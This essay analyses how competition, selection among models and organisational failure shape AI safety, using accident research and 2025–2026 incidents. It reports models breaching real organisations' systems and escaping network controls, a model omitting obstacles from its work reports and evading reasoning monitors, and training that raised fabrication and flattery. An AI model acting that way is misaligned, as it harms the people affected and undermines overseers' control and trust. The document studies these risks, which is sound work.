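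Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. The company may have been fitting the standard to what it could achieve by a launch date. Even if it was, the date may have had nothing to do with competitors.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach High capability in cybersecurity, is partly about the wording of the company's safety framework. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI argued that it needed safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour only if the hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. In the framework, those words appear in the description of the risk. Under the list of requirements beside it, which does not mention autonomy, the safeguards must be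 in place before large-scale internal use. The critics' reading fits the text better, but a company could misread its own rule even if it had no competitors.

### Developers that stopped

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down unilaterally, which a company in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would not do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported two triggers: OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also made closer monitoring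 compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 per cent more computation, so a 50-day run would take about 60 days on the same machines.

An existing rule may have contributed. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of any model with Critical capability until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed Astra at that level. A voluntary rule with a definite trigger can evidently have some effect even when companies are competing closely, although OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time and so was partly setting the standard it had to meet.

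Another stop followed within weeks. On 20 September a model in training exploited a gap in OpenAI's network controls and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report of OpenAI's own account. Training would then have resumed in early October, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in mid-November that it had resumed "only recently", so OpenAI may have restarted in stages.

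In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was nearly ready for release. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Bloomberg quoted OpenAI as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. These safety problems are also defects that customers would notice. A business that asks an AI agent to tidy its invoices does not want it to change the payroll, so competition for customers gave OpenAI a reason to wait. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how the company would treat a danger that its customers could not see.

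GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, and OpenAI advertised that it beat Anthropic's best model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The comparison is with GPT-6, not the shelved GPT-6.1, so the delay may still have produced a better model than the one OpenAI held back. The release date is equally consistent with a race with Anthropic and with the work simply being finished.

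Anthropic has slowed some of its work too. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian summary of an Axios investigation, reports that the company delayed a stage of pre-training, the first and broadest phase of a model's training, to strengthen security. It also suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew of discussions at the two companies about keeping future models in-house or halting the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had announced such a decision for its next generation of models. A developer that kept a model in-house would still be competing, because its researchers could use the model to build the next one. Anthropic also said that internal use still carries risks.

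OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". These pauses rule out the crudest version of the race argument, in which no developer gives up speed unless its rivals do. They fit a version in which developers take care to avoid failures that would hurt themselves, because OpenAI's stated reasons concern the behaviour of its own models, and it first paused after a break-in that had already embarrassed it. It is much less clear how long a company would pause over a danger that had not yet appeared.

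### The calls for restraint

When Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Assurance alone would be enough in a stag hunt, but in a true prisoner's dilemma the companies would need penalties.

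Investors' reaction is more informative than the leaders' agreement because it cost investors money. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay. Other news may have contributed, but the fall suggests that investors expected a slowdown to reduce profits, and a chief executive who slowed down alone would have to expect the same. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Mills writes that frontier developers have to earn a return on that spending, which means outpacing their competitors and keeping customers from moving to cheaper models that anyone can download. An agreement among the leading American companies would not constrain the suppliers of those cheaper models.

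Governments could supply the missing assurance by binding every company at once, but US President Donald Trump has declined to do so. In September he repeated that he would not slow the technology down, writing, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Without a legal limit, the companies have proposed more oversight by outside evaluators. Mills reports doubts about the independence of some of these evaluators, because they have close ties to the industry and draw on some of the same funders.

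On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra five days earlier. Someone who wants everyone to stop but expects stopping alone to achieve nothing would act the same way, so the release does not necessarily make his call hypocritical.

### Other reasons to hurry or to wait

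A company without close rivals would still have reasons to move quickly, most obviously money. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public, and Mills argues that they need better and better models to justify their valuations. But a planned share sale can also push a company towards caution, because it makes a public failure more expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that safety concerns would delay the company's listing, and by November OpenAI had put it off until the following year.

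Liability probably explains some of the caution. People who expect companies to make AI safe point out that courts could hold the companies responsible if they do not. An identifiable victim can sue after a break-in, which gives a developer a strong reason to prevent the next one. Liability is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would leave the company unable to pay damages.

A company might remove a promise from its voluntary framework and still have a legal duty to do much the same thing, so the framework's text can make the loss look larger than it is. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European law, and Anthropic also deals with legal requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Legal duties do not explain what happened to Anthropic's pledge, however, because the company itself complained that governments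 had acted too slowly.

Concern for reputation can make competition raise standards. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have done so. However, publishing a framework is much easier than halting a training run, so the spread of frameworks shows that developers will copy one another's easy precautions. The race models predict that competition will discourage more burdensome ones.

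Sincere disagreement about risk is the hardest explanation to separate from competition. Anthropic's leaders may believe that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier, and that pausing alone would therefore do harm. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has since given talks to current employees, told Mills that people at the companies continually ask themselves whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys". But the belief that pausing alone does harm makes sense only if less careful rivals would carry on. A well-meaning company can therefore join a race because it worries about safety, and there may be no clear answer to whether it acted from principle or from competitive pressure.

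### Evidence that companies choose to publish

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have reasons to present it selectively. Citing "a collective action problem" when dropping a promise is more flattering than citing a desire for more revenue, so Anthropic's statement may overstate the role of rivals. A company that cut a test short because a competitor was about to launch would have a strong reason not to disclose it. The public record therefore probably overstates how often competition leads companies to change their policies and understates how often it leads them to skip tests.

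The timing of tests would be harder for a company to misrepresent. Suppose an auditor knew when testing of each model began and ended, and what the testers had originally planned. If tests regularly ended early when a rival's launch was near but ran to their planned length at other times, competition would be the most likely cause, whatever the company said about its motives. OpenAI's framework commits it to publish the scope and results of its tests and the reasons for each major release, but does not require it to publish how long the testing took.

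## Can selection spread harmful traits that nobody chose?

Selection among competing developers, products or models could make AI less safe by changing which ones remain. Unlike a race, it doesn't require any developer to change its choices, such as by cutting a test short to keep up with a rival. Suppose five companies test their chatbots carefully, five test them carelessly, and none ever changes its practices. If the careless companies release sooner and win more customers, they will grow while some of the careful ones close, and the average chatbot in use will become less safe.

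Anthropic's argument against pausing alone was partly about selection, since it concerned which developers would remain at the frontier.

### What selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are enough for natural selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) states them as variation (individuals differ), retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others). "Fitness" means only how fast a variant spreads, not how good it is. The conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply to AI at several levels.

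| | Variation | Retention | Differential fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Developers train versions on different data and rewards | New versions reuse old weights, data and methods | Developers build on some versions and drop others |
| **Products** | Chatbots differ in tone, price and honesty | Each release keeps most of the last one's features, and rivals imitate popular ones | Customers adopt some and abandon others |
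| **Firms** | Companies differ in how much they test | Procedures and habits outlast the staff who began them | Investors and customers make some grow and others fail |

The levels can pull in different directions. A developer may keep its most honest model while customers flock to a rival's more flattering product.

Selection among firms is the form of selection least like biological evolution. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich treat the growth of empires as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because empires grow without clearly reproducing. A company that doubles its staff is a similar case. There are also very few frontier developers, so one lucky product or one lawsuit can affect a firm's success more than any lasting difference in how carefully the firms work.

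### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one round of copying to the next. Let *z* be the amount of the trait an individual has and *w* the number of copies it leaves. Then

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

- Δ*z̄* is the change in the trait's average.
- *w̄* is the average number of copies per individual.
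- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance between copying and the trait. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, so this term measures selection.
- E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average difference between individuals and their copies, counting those with many copies more heavily. This term measures what happens to the trait in transmission.

Suppose 10 per cent of the sales chatbots in use deceive customers. These have a *z* of 1, and the honest ones have a *z* of 0. The deceptive chatbots sell more, so shops copy them 10 per cent more often, which makes *w* 1.1 for them and 1 for the rest. If every copy is exact, the second term is zero. The covariance is the deceptive share times the honest share times the difference in *w*, or 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Dividing this by *w̄*, which is 1.01, shows that the deceptive share rises by about 0.9 percentage points, to 10.9 per cent.

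The ratio of deceptive to honest chatbots starts at 1 to 9 and grows by 10 per cent each round. After 25 rounds it is 1.1²⁵/9, or about 1.2, so about 55 per cent of the chatbots are deceptive. After 50 rounds, 93 per cent are deceptive.

Deception can spread without any shopkeeper wanting it or knowing about it, because they all copy what sells. This can happen even if deception doesn't cause the sales. If the deceptive chatbots also happened to be faster and customers cared only about speed, deception would still spread.

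The second term shows how much correction would stop this. If developers correct one in 20 deceptive copies each round, their share still rises but levels off at 45 per cent. If developers correct one in 11, the share falls from the start. Modest but steady correction can therefore overcome a modest advantage, but if deception doubled the rate of copying, developers would have to correct half of all deceptive copies each round to be sure of reversing its spread.

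### Hendrycks's argument, premise by premise

Dan Hendrycks, who also led the work on the four-part taxonomy of catastrophic risks, argues that selection will produce AI systems that act against human interests. His argument has six premises:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ, because armies, companies and individuals want different things.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse designs, data and training environments.
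3. Some agents will spread faster than others. Together with the first two premises, this means that natural selection applies to AI.
4. Traits that harm people can help an agent spread.
5. The forces that lead animals and people to cooperate will not make AI systems kind to humans.
6. Competition will be intense enough, and generations of AI short enough, for selection to overcome developers' precautions.

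He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control if those agents are also more intelligent than humans.

To support the fourth premise, Hendrycks compares an agent told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options, so it will do better whenever it can gain from breaking the law unnoticed. An agent built into a company's daily operations is also more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. An agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, since trainers can reward only what they believe to be true.

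The fifth premise depends on what people could offer AI systems far more capable than themselves. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. Kin selection favours helping those who share one's inherited information, and AI systems share much more of it with one another than with us. Group selection favours effective groups, and a group of AI systems might be more effective without human members. More intelligent systems might also become more moral, but Hendrycks points out that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the systems act on them.

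In this argument, "selfish" broadly means any behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, whatever its intent. Hendrycks therefore says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish. Hendrycks and colleagues also apply the word to AI systems that help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. The power loom was selfish by this standard too. The broad meaning makes the fourth premise easier to accept, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming, because a technology can be selfish in this sense without resisting being turned off.

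The sixth premise is the hardest to establish. Hendrycks writes that once the basic conditions hold, the only question left is how intense the selection pressure is. But that intensity can reverse the result, as the effect of correcting one copy in 11 shows. His main historical evidence is the move from chess programs with rules that people could inspect to systems that learn for themselves, and then to language models whose abilities surprise their makers. Each step improved performance but reduced transparency. Researchers largely understood this tradeoff when they made it, so the history is evidence of deliberate choice at least as much as of selection.

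### Wild or domesticated?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they note that dog breeding does too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, so many breeds became meek and obedient. In their view, Hendrycks uses a minimal definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions that follow only from *blind* selection, in which no intelligent agent decides what reproduces.

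Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed for survival. AI development also differs from typical biological evolution in that engineers borrow ideas across competing lineages, redesign whole systems at once, and can partly foresee the effects of a change. Boudry and Friederich treat these as differences of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who ranks evolving populations from paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones.

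A domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could likewise select its AI systems for lethality. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human control, would be a grave danger. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry called Darwinian selection a proven source of selfish and aggressive creatures that works in computers as well as in living things. He finds it strange that discussions of AI risk neglect selection and focus instead on the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power as a means to its goals. He thinks that idea rests on contested assumptions.

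Natural selection could make AI selfish only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. An intelligent AI might hide its selfishness from developers who are trying to breed it out, but Boudry and Friederich answer that a system which hides its selfishness in order to survive must already be selfish, so this objection assumes the selfishness it needs to explain.

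This is a good answer to the worry about scheming, but a breeder can also miss a trait that nothing is hiding. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Breeders who wanted dogs with flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. A chatbot can likewise overstate its confidence without hiding or wanting anything. If users like confident answers and can't check them, a developer who selects for their approval will get a more overconfident chatbot.

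Dog breeding is also a poor analogy for selection when nobody controls the whole population. One AI developer can discard its own deceptive models but not those of its rivals. Boudry and Friederich recognise that a market can produce results that none of its members intended, but they argue that even ruthless competition need not favour selfishness, and they compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. The comparison is more reassuring about visible harms, such as crashes, than about harms that customers enjoy or never discover.

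Their argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI systems will evolve a drive to dominate while people still choose which ones to copy. It does not rule out the more modest claim that selection by customers spreads dishonesty and flattery. Researchers have begun to test this claim.

### Training for customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to please a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini played 20 characters who each picked a favourite. The researchers then trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience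 thought of both messages. The model had instructions to stay faithful to its source throughout.

Lewontin's conditions hold here in miniature. The messages vary, the audience decides which ones survive, and training makes later messages resemble the winners.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The second column shows how far the trained model's vote share exceeded 50 per cent when it competed with its untrained version. "Misleading" means misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two, as judged by GPT-4o.

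| Model and task | Gain in votes | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou also measured populist language in speeches and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts. Harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models, both methods and all five traits. In the two exceptions, disinformation fell in Llama's social media posts.

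The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 40 per cent, but with 1,024 products that is a rise from about nine misleading pitches to 13, with almost no gain in votes. Its disinformation on social media nearly tripled, from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The abstract also combines figures from different runs. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the training method that gained 6.3 points raised deception by only 5.7 per cent. Its election figures take the gain in votes from Llama and the rises in disinformation and populism from Qwen.

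The measures are also rough. The check for disinformation flagged any number missing from the source, whether or not it was false. In one example, the model changed an article's "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80. The check for populism looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which a candidate may use sincerely.

The results depended heavily on the audience. The first audience was a set of short character sketches, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and where they lived, harmful content rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism still increased for both models, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

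When El and Zou tested one result on people, the trained Llama's product descriptions won 56.2 per cent of 925 choices by 38 participants, close to its gain with the simulated audience. This shows that the training made the descriptions more persuasive to humans, but not that the false claims persuaded them. The participants also never received the products. A real customer whose "silicone" phone case turned out to be hard plastic might return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish fabrication in this way.

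Both messages in each training comparison came from the same model, so the experiment involved no race between developers. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model in exactly the same way. The results are therefore evidence about selection for approval, whether or not the developer has rivals.

### Later experiments

Some studies from 2026 examine the same pressure as El and Zou's experiment, though none repeats it exactly. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. One model played the prosecutor and tried to persuade another, the juror, to convict. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how far it moved the juror's belief. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so they could identify invented claims more reliably than El and Zou could.

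When the juror started out doubtful, the prosecutor's fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 steps of training. It also fabricated more when it later played a house seller and a nutritionist, roles it had not been trained in. Wei and colleagues then examined 8,800 dialogues to see which of 42 strategies were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, after allowing for the strength of each case. This comes close to measuring the covariance term in Price's equation. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure to believe were among the strategies with the strongest association. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes, so the reward did not have to favour dishonesty.

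Some of the fabrications were not lies. As training went on, the prosecutor's inventions became more obvious, yet the model became worse at recognising them as inventions. This supports the idea that selection can spread a harmful trait without any intent to deceive. One weakness of the experiment is that the same model played the juror and judged which claims were false. It is also unclear how closely human jurors' responses would match the model's.

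Wei and colleagues also tested remedies and got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and a penalty for misconduct. A penalty reduces the advantage of dishonest messages, so selection favors them less. Teaching the model to spot fabrications did not reliably help by itself, presumably because fabricating was still rewarded.

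Other results are mixed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining agents in simulation and warns that the risk could arise wherever people train agents to maximise financial gain. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of training by trial and reward, while training aimed at honesty made the model lie less often. Wei and colleagues used 100 steps, so 50 may have been too few, but selection for success evidently does not always produce more deception.

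### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

For the update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the scores it uses to reward responses in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The company then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before releasing the update.

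OpenAI launched the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

User approval acted as a selection pressure twice here, first on responses during training and then on the whole update during the trial. OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage flattery, and nobody seems to have chosen it, but people did decide to train on thumbs-up clicks and to launch the update despite the testers' doubts. OpenAI calls its early account an assessment and gives no figure for how much the clicks contributed, so the case is an example of the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is.

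The episode also supports both sides of the argument about domestication. The developer noticed the flattery and removed it within days, as Boudry and Friederich would predict. But the flattery was blatant, and a subtler bias that users liked just as much could have passed the same trial and remained in the model.

### Telling selection from choice

Suppose two companies each have half of a market. Company A's chatbot misleads users in 2 per cent of its answers and company B's in 6 per cent, so the average is 4 per cent. A year later the average is 5 per cent. This could have happened in two ways:

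| | A's rate | B's rate | B's share of the market | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 2% | 6% | 50% | 4% |
| **Selection** | 2% | 6% | 75% | 5% |
| **Change within a company** | 4% | 6% | 50% | 5% |

In the second row, neither company has changed, and the whole increase comes from customers moving to B. In the third row, customers have stayed where they were, and A has become less honest. The Price equation separates these two causes. Its first term accounts for all of the increase in the second row, and its second term accounts for all of it in the third. To apply the equation to real companies, researchers would need regular measurements of each product's honesty and number of users.

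A change within a company may still result from selection among its models or their responses. An experiment could settle this by training one copy of a model on the responses that users preferred and another on responses picked at random. If only the first became more flattering, users' preferences would be the cause. El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones, so they cannot rule out that some of the rise came from training a model on its own writing, regardless of which messages the audience preferred.

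Internal records would also help, because selection can turn into deliberate choice once somebody notices it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the launch but had not measured it in the update. If a company measures sycophancy, sees that it keeps users coming back and releases the model for that reason, the company has chosen the trait, even if selection first produced it.

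## How do organisations cause accidents that nobody in them wants?

Some of OpenAI's testers thought the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company had no test that could have backed up their unease and justified delaying the release. An organisational failure is harm that comes from an organisation's procedures, communication, priorities or oversight. Most research on such failures concerns reactors, aircraft and spacecraft, and researchers disagree about how far good management can prevent them.

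### Can a well-run system still fail?

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on their pipes closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had shut, because the light responded to the electrical command and not to the valve itself. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

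Each fault was small, and the operators could not see how the faults combined. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly the parts are coupled. Interactions are linear if the parts affect one another in a familiar sequence, and complex if they do so in ways that people did not plan and cannot easily observe. The tighter the coupling, the less time people have to stop and improvise.

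| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research and development firms |

Perrow thought that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling would have serious accidents however well people ran them. To handle complex interactions, staff on the spot need the freedom to investigate and use their judgement, but tight coupling requires them to carry out prescribed steps at once, under central control. An organisation cannot fully do both. Accidents in such systems are therefore "normal" in the sense of being built in, though they may be rare. Extra safety devices help less than one would expect, because each adds more interactions. Perrow concluded that some technologies, including nuclear power, were not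 worth keeping.

Some organisations run hazardous technology with remarkably few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, describes one example, US Navy aircraft carriers. In routine work the crew followed the chain of command. When the pace rose, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations if he saw danger. If this account is right, an organisation can switch between central and local control, which Perrow thought it could not do well.

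The two schools agree that such systems are hard to run, but disagree about whether training, spare capacity and a habit of reporting mistakes can make up for complexity and tight coupling. The accident record doesn't easily settle this. Perrow gave no accident rate, so ten safe years on an aircraft carrier are compatible with his theory. The Berkeley group can explain a disaster by saying the organisation had stopped being highly reliable.

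In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan (1993) looked for a fair test in the US nuclear arsenal, which seemed to support the Berkeley view because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. He found many near misses. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed close to the early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland. Its task was to confirm that the station had not been attacked. If a bomb had gone off, the explosion might have been mistaken for the very attack the flight was meant to rule out. Sagan judged that the evidence favoured Perrow, although the absence of an accidental war also needs explaining.

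### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. The design did not allow for any damage to such rings, but engineers had first seen some in 1981.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why NASA kept flying the space shuttle despite repeated damage to its O-rings. Each time a ring came back damaged, engineers studied it, found that some margin remained or that a second ring would hold, and recorded the risk as acceptable. When the next damage was somewhat worse, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. Nobody had to break a rule, because engineers loosened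 the standard in small, documented steps. Her theory predicts that investigators of such accidents will find a history of warnings that people saw, discussed and explained away.

Success made the warnings easier to explain away. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, mostly from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from management. The shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss. But even if the risk was one in 100 per flight, there was a 79 per cent chance of 24 successes in a row, so the record gave managers almost no reason to prefer their own figure.

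### Layers of defence and false beliefs

The psychologist James Reason was more interested in how weaknesses combine than in why people accept them. In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, he pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as an operator's slip. Others are latent conditions, which may go unnoticed for years, like the former contractor's account in the hypothetical theft of a model. Reason's picture implies that punishing the operator leaves most of the holes open. It does little to explain why several layers might fail together, which can happen when the same tired or underfunded management makes holes in all of them.

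*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, by the engineer Nancy Leveson (2004), treats safety as a problem of control and introduced STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). A thermostat, for example, needs a target, a way to act on the heating, and a reading of the room's temperature. A thermostat beside a hot radiator will leave the room cold even though every part works, because its reading is higher than the temperature in the rest of the room.

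Leveson applies the same analysis to operators, managers, regulators and legislators, each of whom has to keep the level below within safe limits. At each level, an investigator using STAMP asks what the people in charge were supposed to prevent, what they believed, and what information would have corrected them. At Three Mile Island, the indicator light misled the operators about the valve. Investigators using Reason's method look for a failed barrier, whereas STAMP can also explain an accident in which no component broke.

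### Did Challenger and Chernobyl happen without competition?

Besides the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, Hendrycks and colleagues use Challenger and Chernobyl to argue that catastrophe can happen without competitive pressure.

The Challenger disaster is a poor example of an organisation causing an accident without outside pressure. The Rogers Commission, which investigated it for the president, found that the nation's reliance on the shuttle had created "relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and planned 24 a year by 1990. It was also competing with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. After NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the commission concluded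 that the managers did so "to accommodate a major customer".

Vaughan accepts that managers were under pressure, but disputes that they knowingly risked lives to meet a launch date, since a disaster would have hurt them far more than a delay. In her account, NASA had promised a cheap shuttle that would fly frequently, to win scarce funds, and over the years its staff came to treat the resulting haste as ordinary engineering. Perrow objected that this overstated the role of culture and understated that of power, because managers had overruled engineers who protested. On either view, outside demands helped shape the decision.

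Chernobyl supports the claim better. On 26 April 1986 the plant's staff disabled several protections to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. The reactor was unstable at low power, and inserting its control rods could briefly increase the reaction. Designers knew about the danger from the rods, but operators had not been clearly told. No rival power company existed, but the need for output still contributed to the accident. A grid controller in Kyiv had delayed the test for hours to keep electricity flowing, which left it to a night shift that had not prepared for it.

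A second shuttle disaster shows the difference between the two kinds of pressure more clearly. Columbia broke up in 2003 after insulating foam had damaged its wing. Investigators found that managers had grown used to foam strikes, much as their predecessors had to damaged seals. The managers were working towards a fixed date in February 2004 for an addition to the International Space Station, but had no competitor trying to get there first.

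Organisational failure can therefore happen without competition, but cases without pressure to produce are much harder to find. Rivals are only one source of that pressure, along with budgets, political promises and customers. The organisation still matters because it decides whether to compromise on safety or on output. NASA's managers in effect asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe. If they had asked for proof that it was safe, they might have delayed the launch despite the same schedule.

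### One evaluator and four developers

Before releasing a powerful model, developers test whether it could carry out cyberattacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into an invented company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Testers switch off the filters that normally block such behaviour so that they can measure what the model can do. Safety then depends heavily on isolating the exercise from real computers.

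In 2026 that separation failed in exercises built by Irregular, a security start-up that tests models for several leading developers. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The exercises had live internet access by mistake, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case five days later, and Meta followed. In September, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that Google had confirmed breaches dating from May.

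| Developer | How it learned of the problem | How it explained the problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Searched its own records in July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face | A misunderstanding with Irregular, and later also faults in the models |
| **OpenAI** | Irregular told it on 29 July | A misconfigured test environment |
| **Meta** | Irregular says it told all affected developers in late July | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" |
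| **Google** | Irregular told it in late July | The model mistook real sites for part of the test, then stopped |

Four companies with different managers and habits had the same kind of accident, so a poor safety culture at any one of them can't be the whole explanation. All four used the same supplier and relied on it to keep the test contained.

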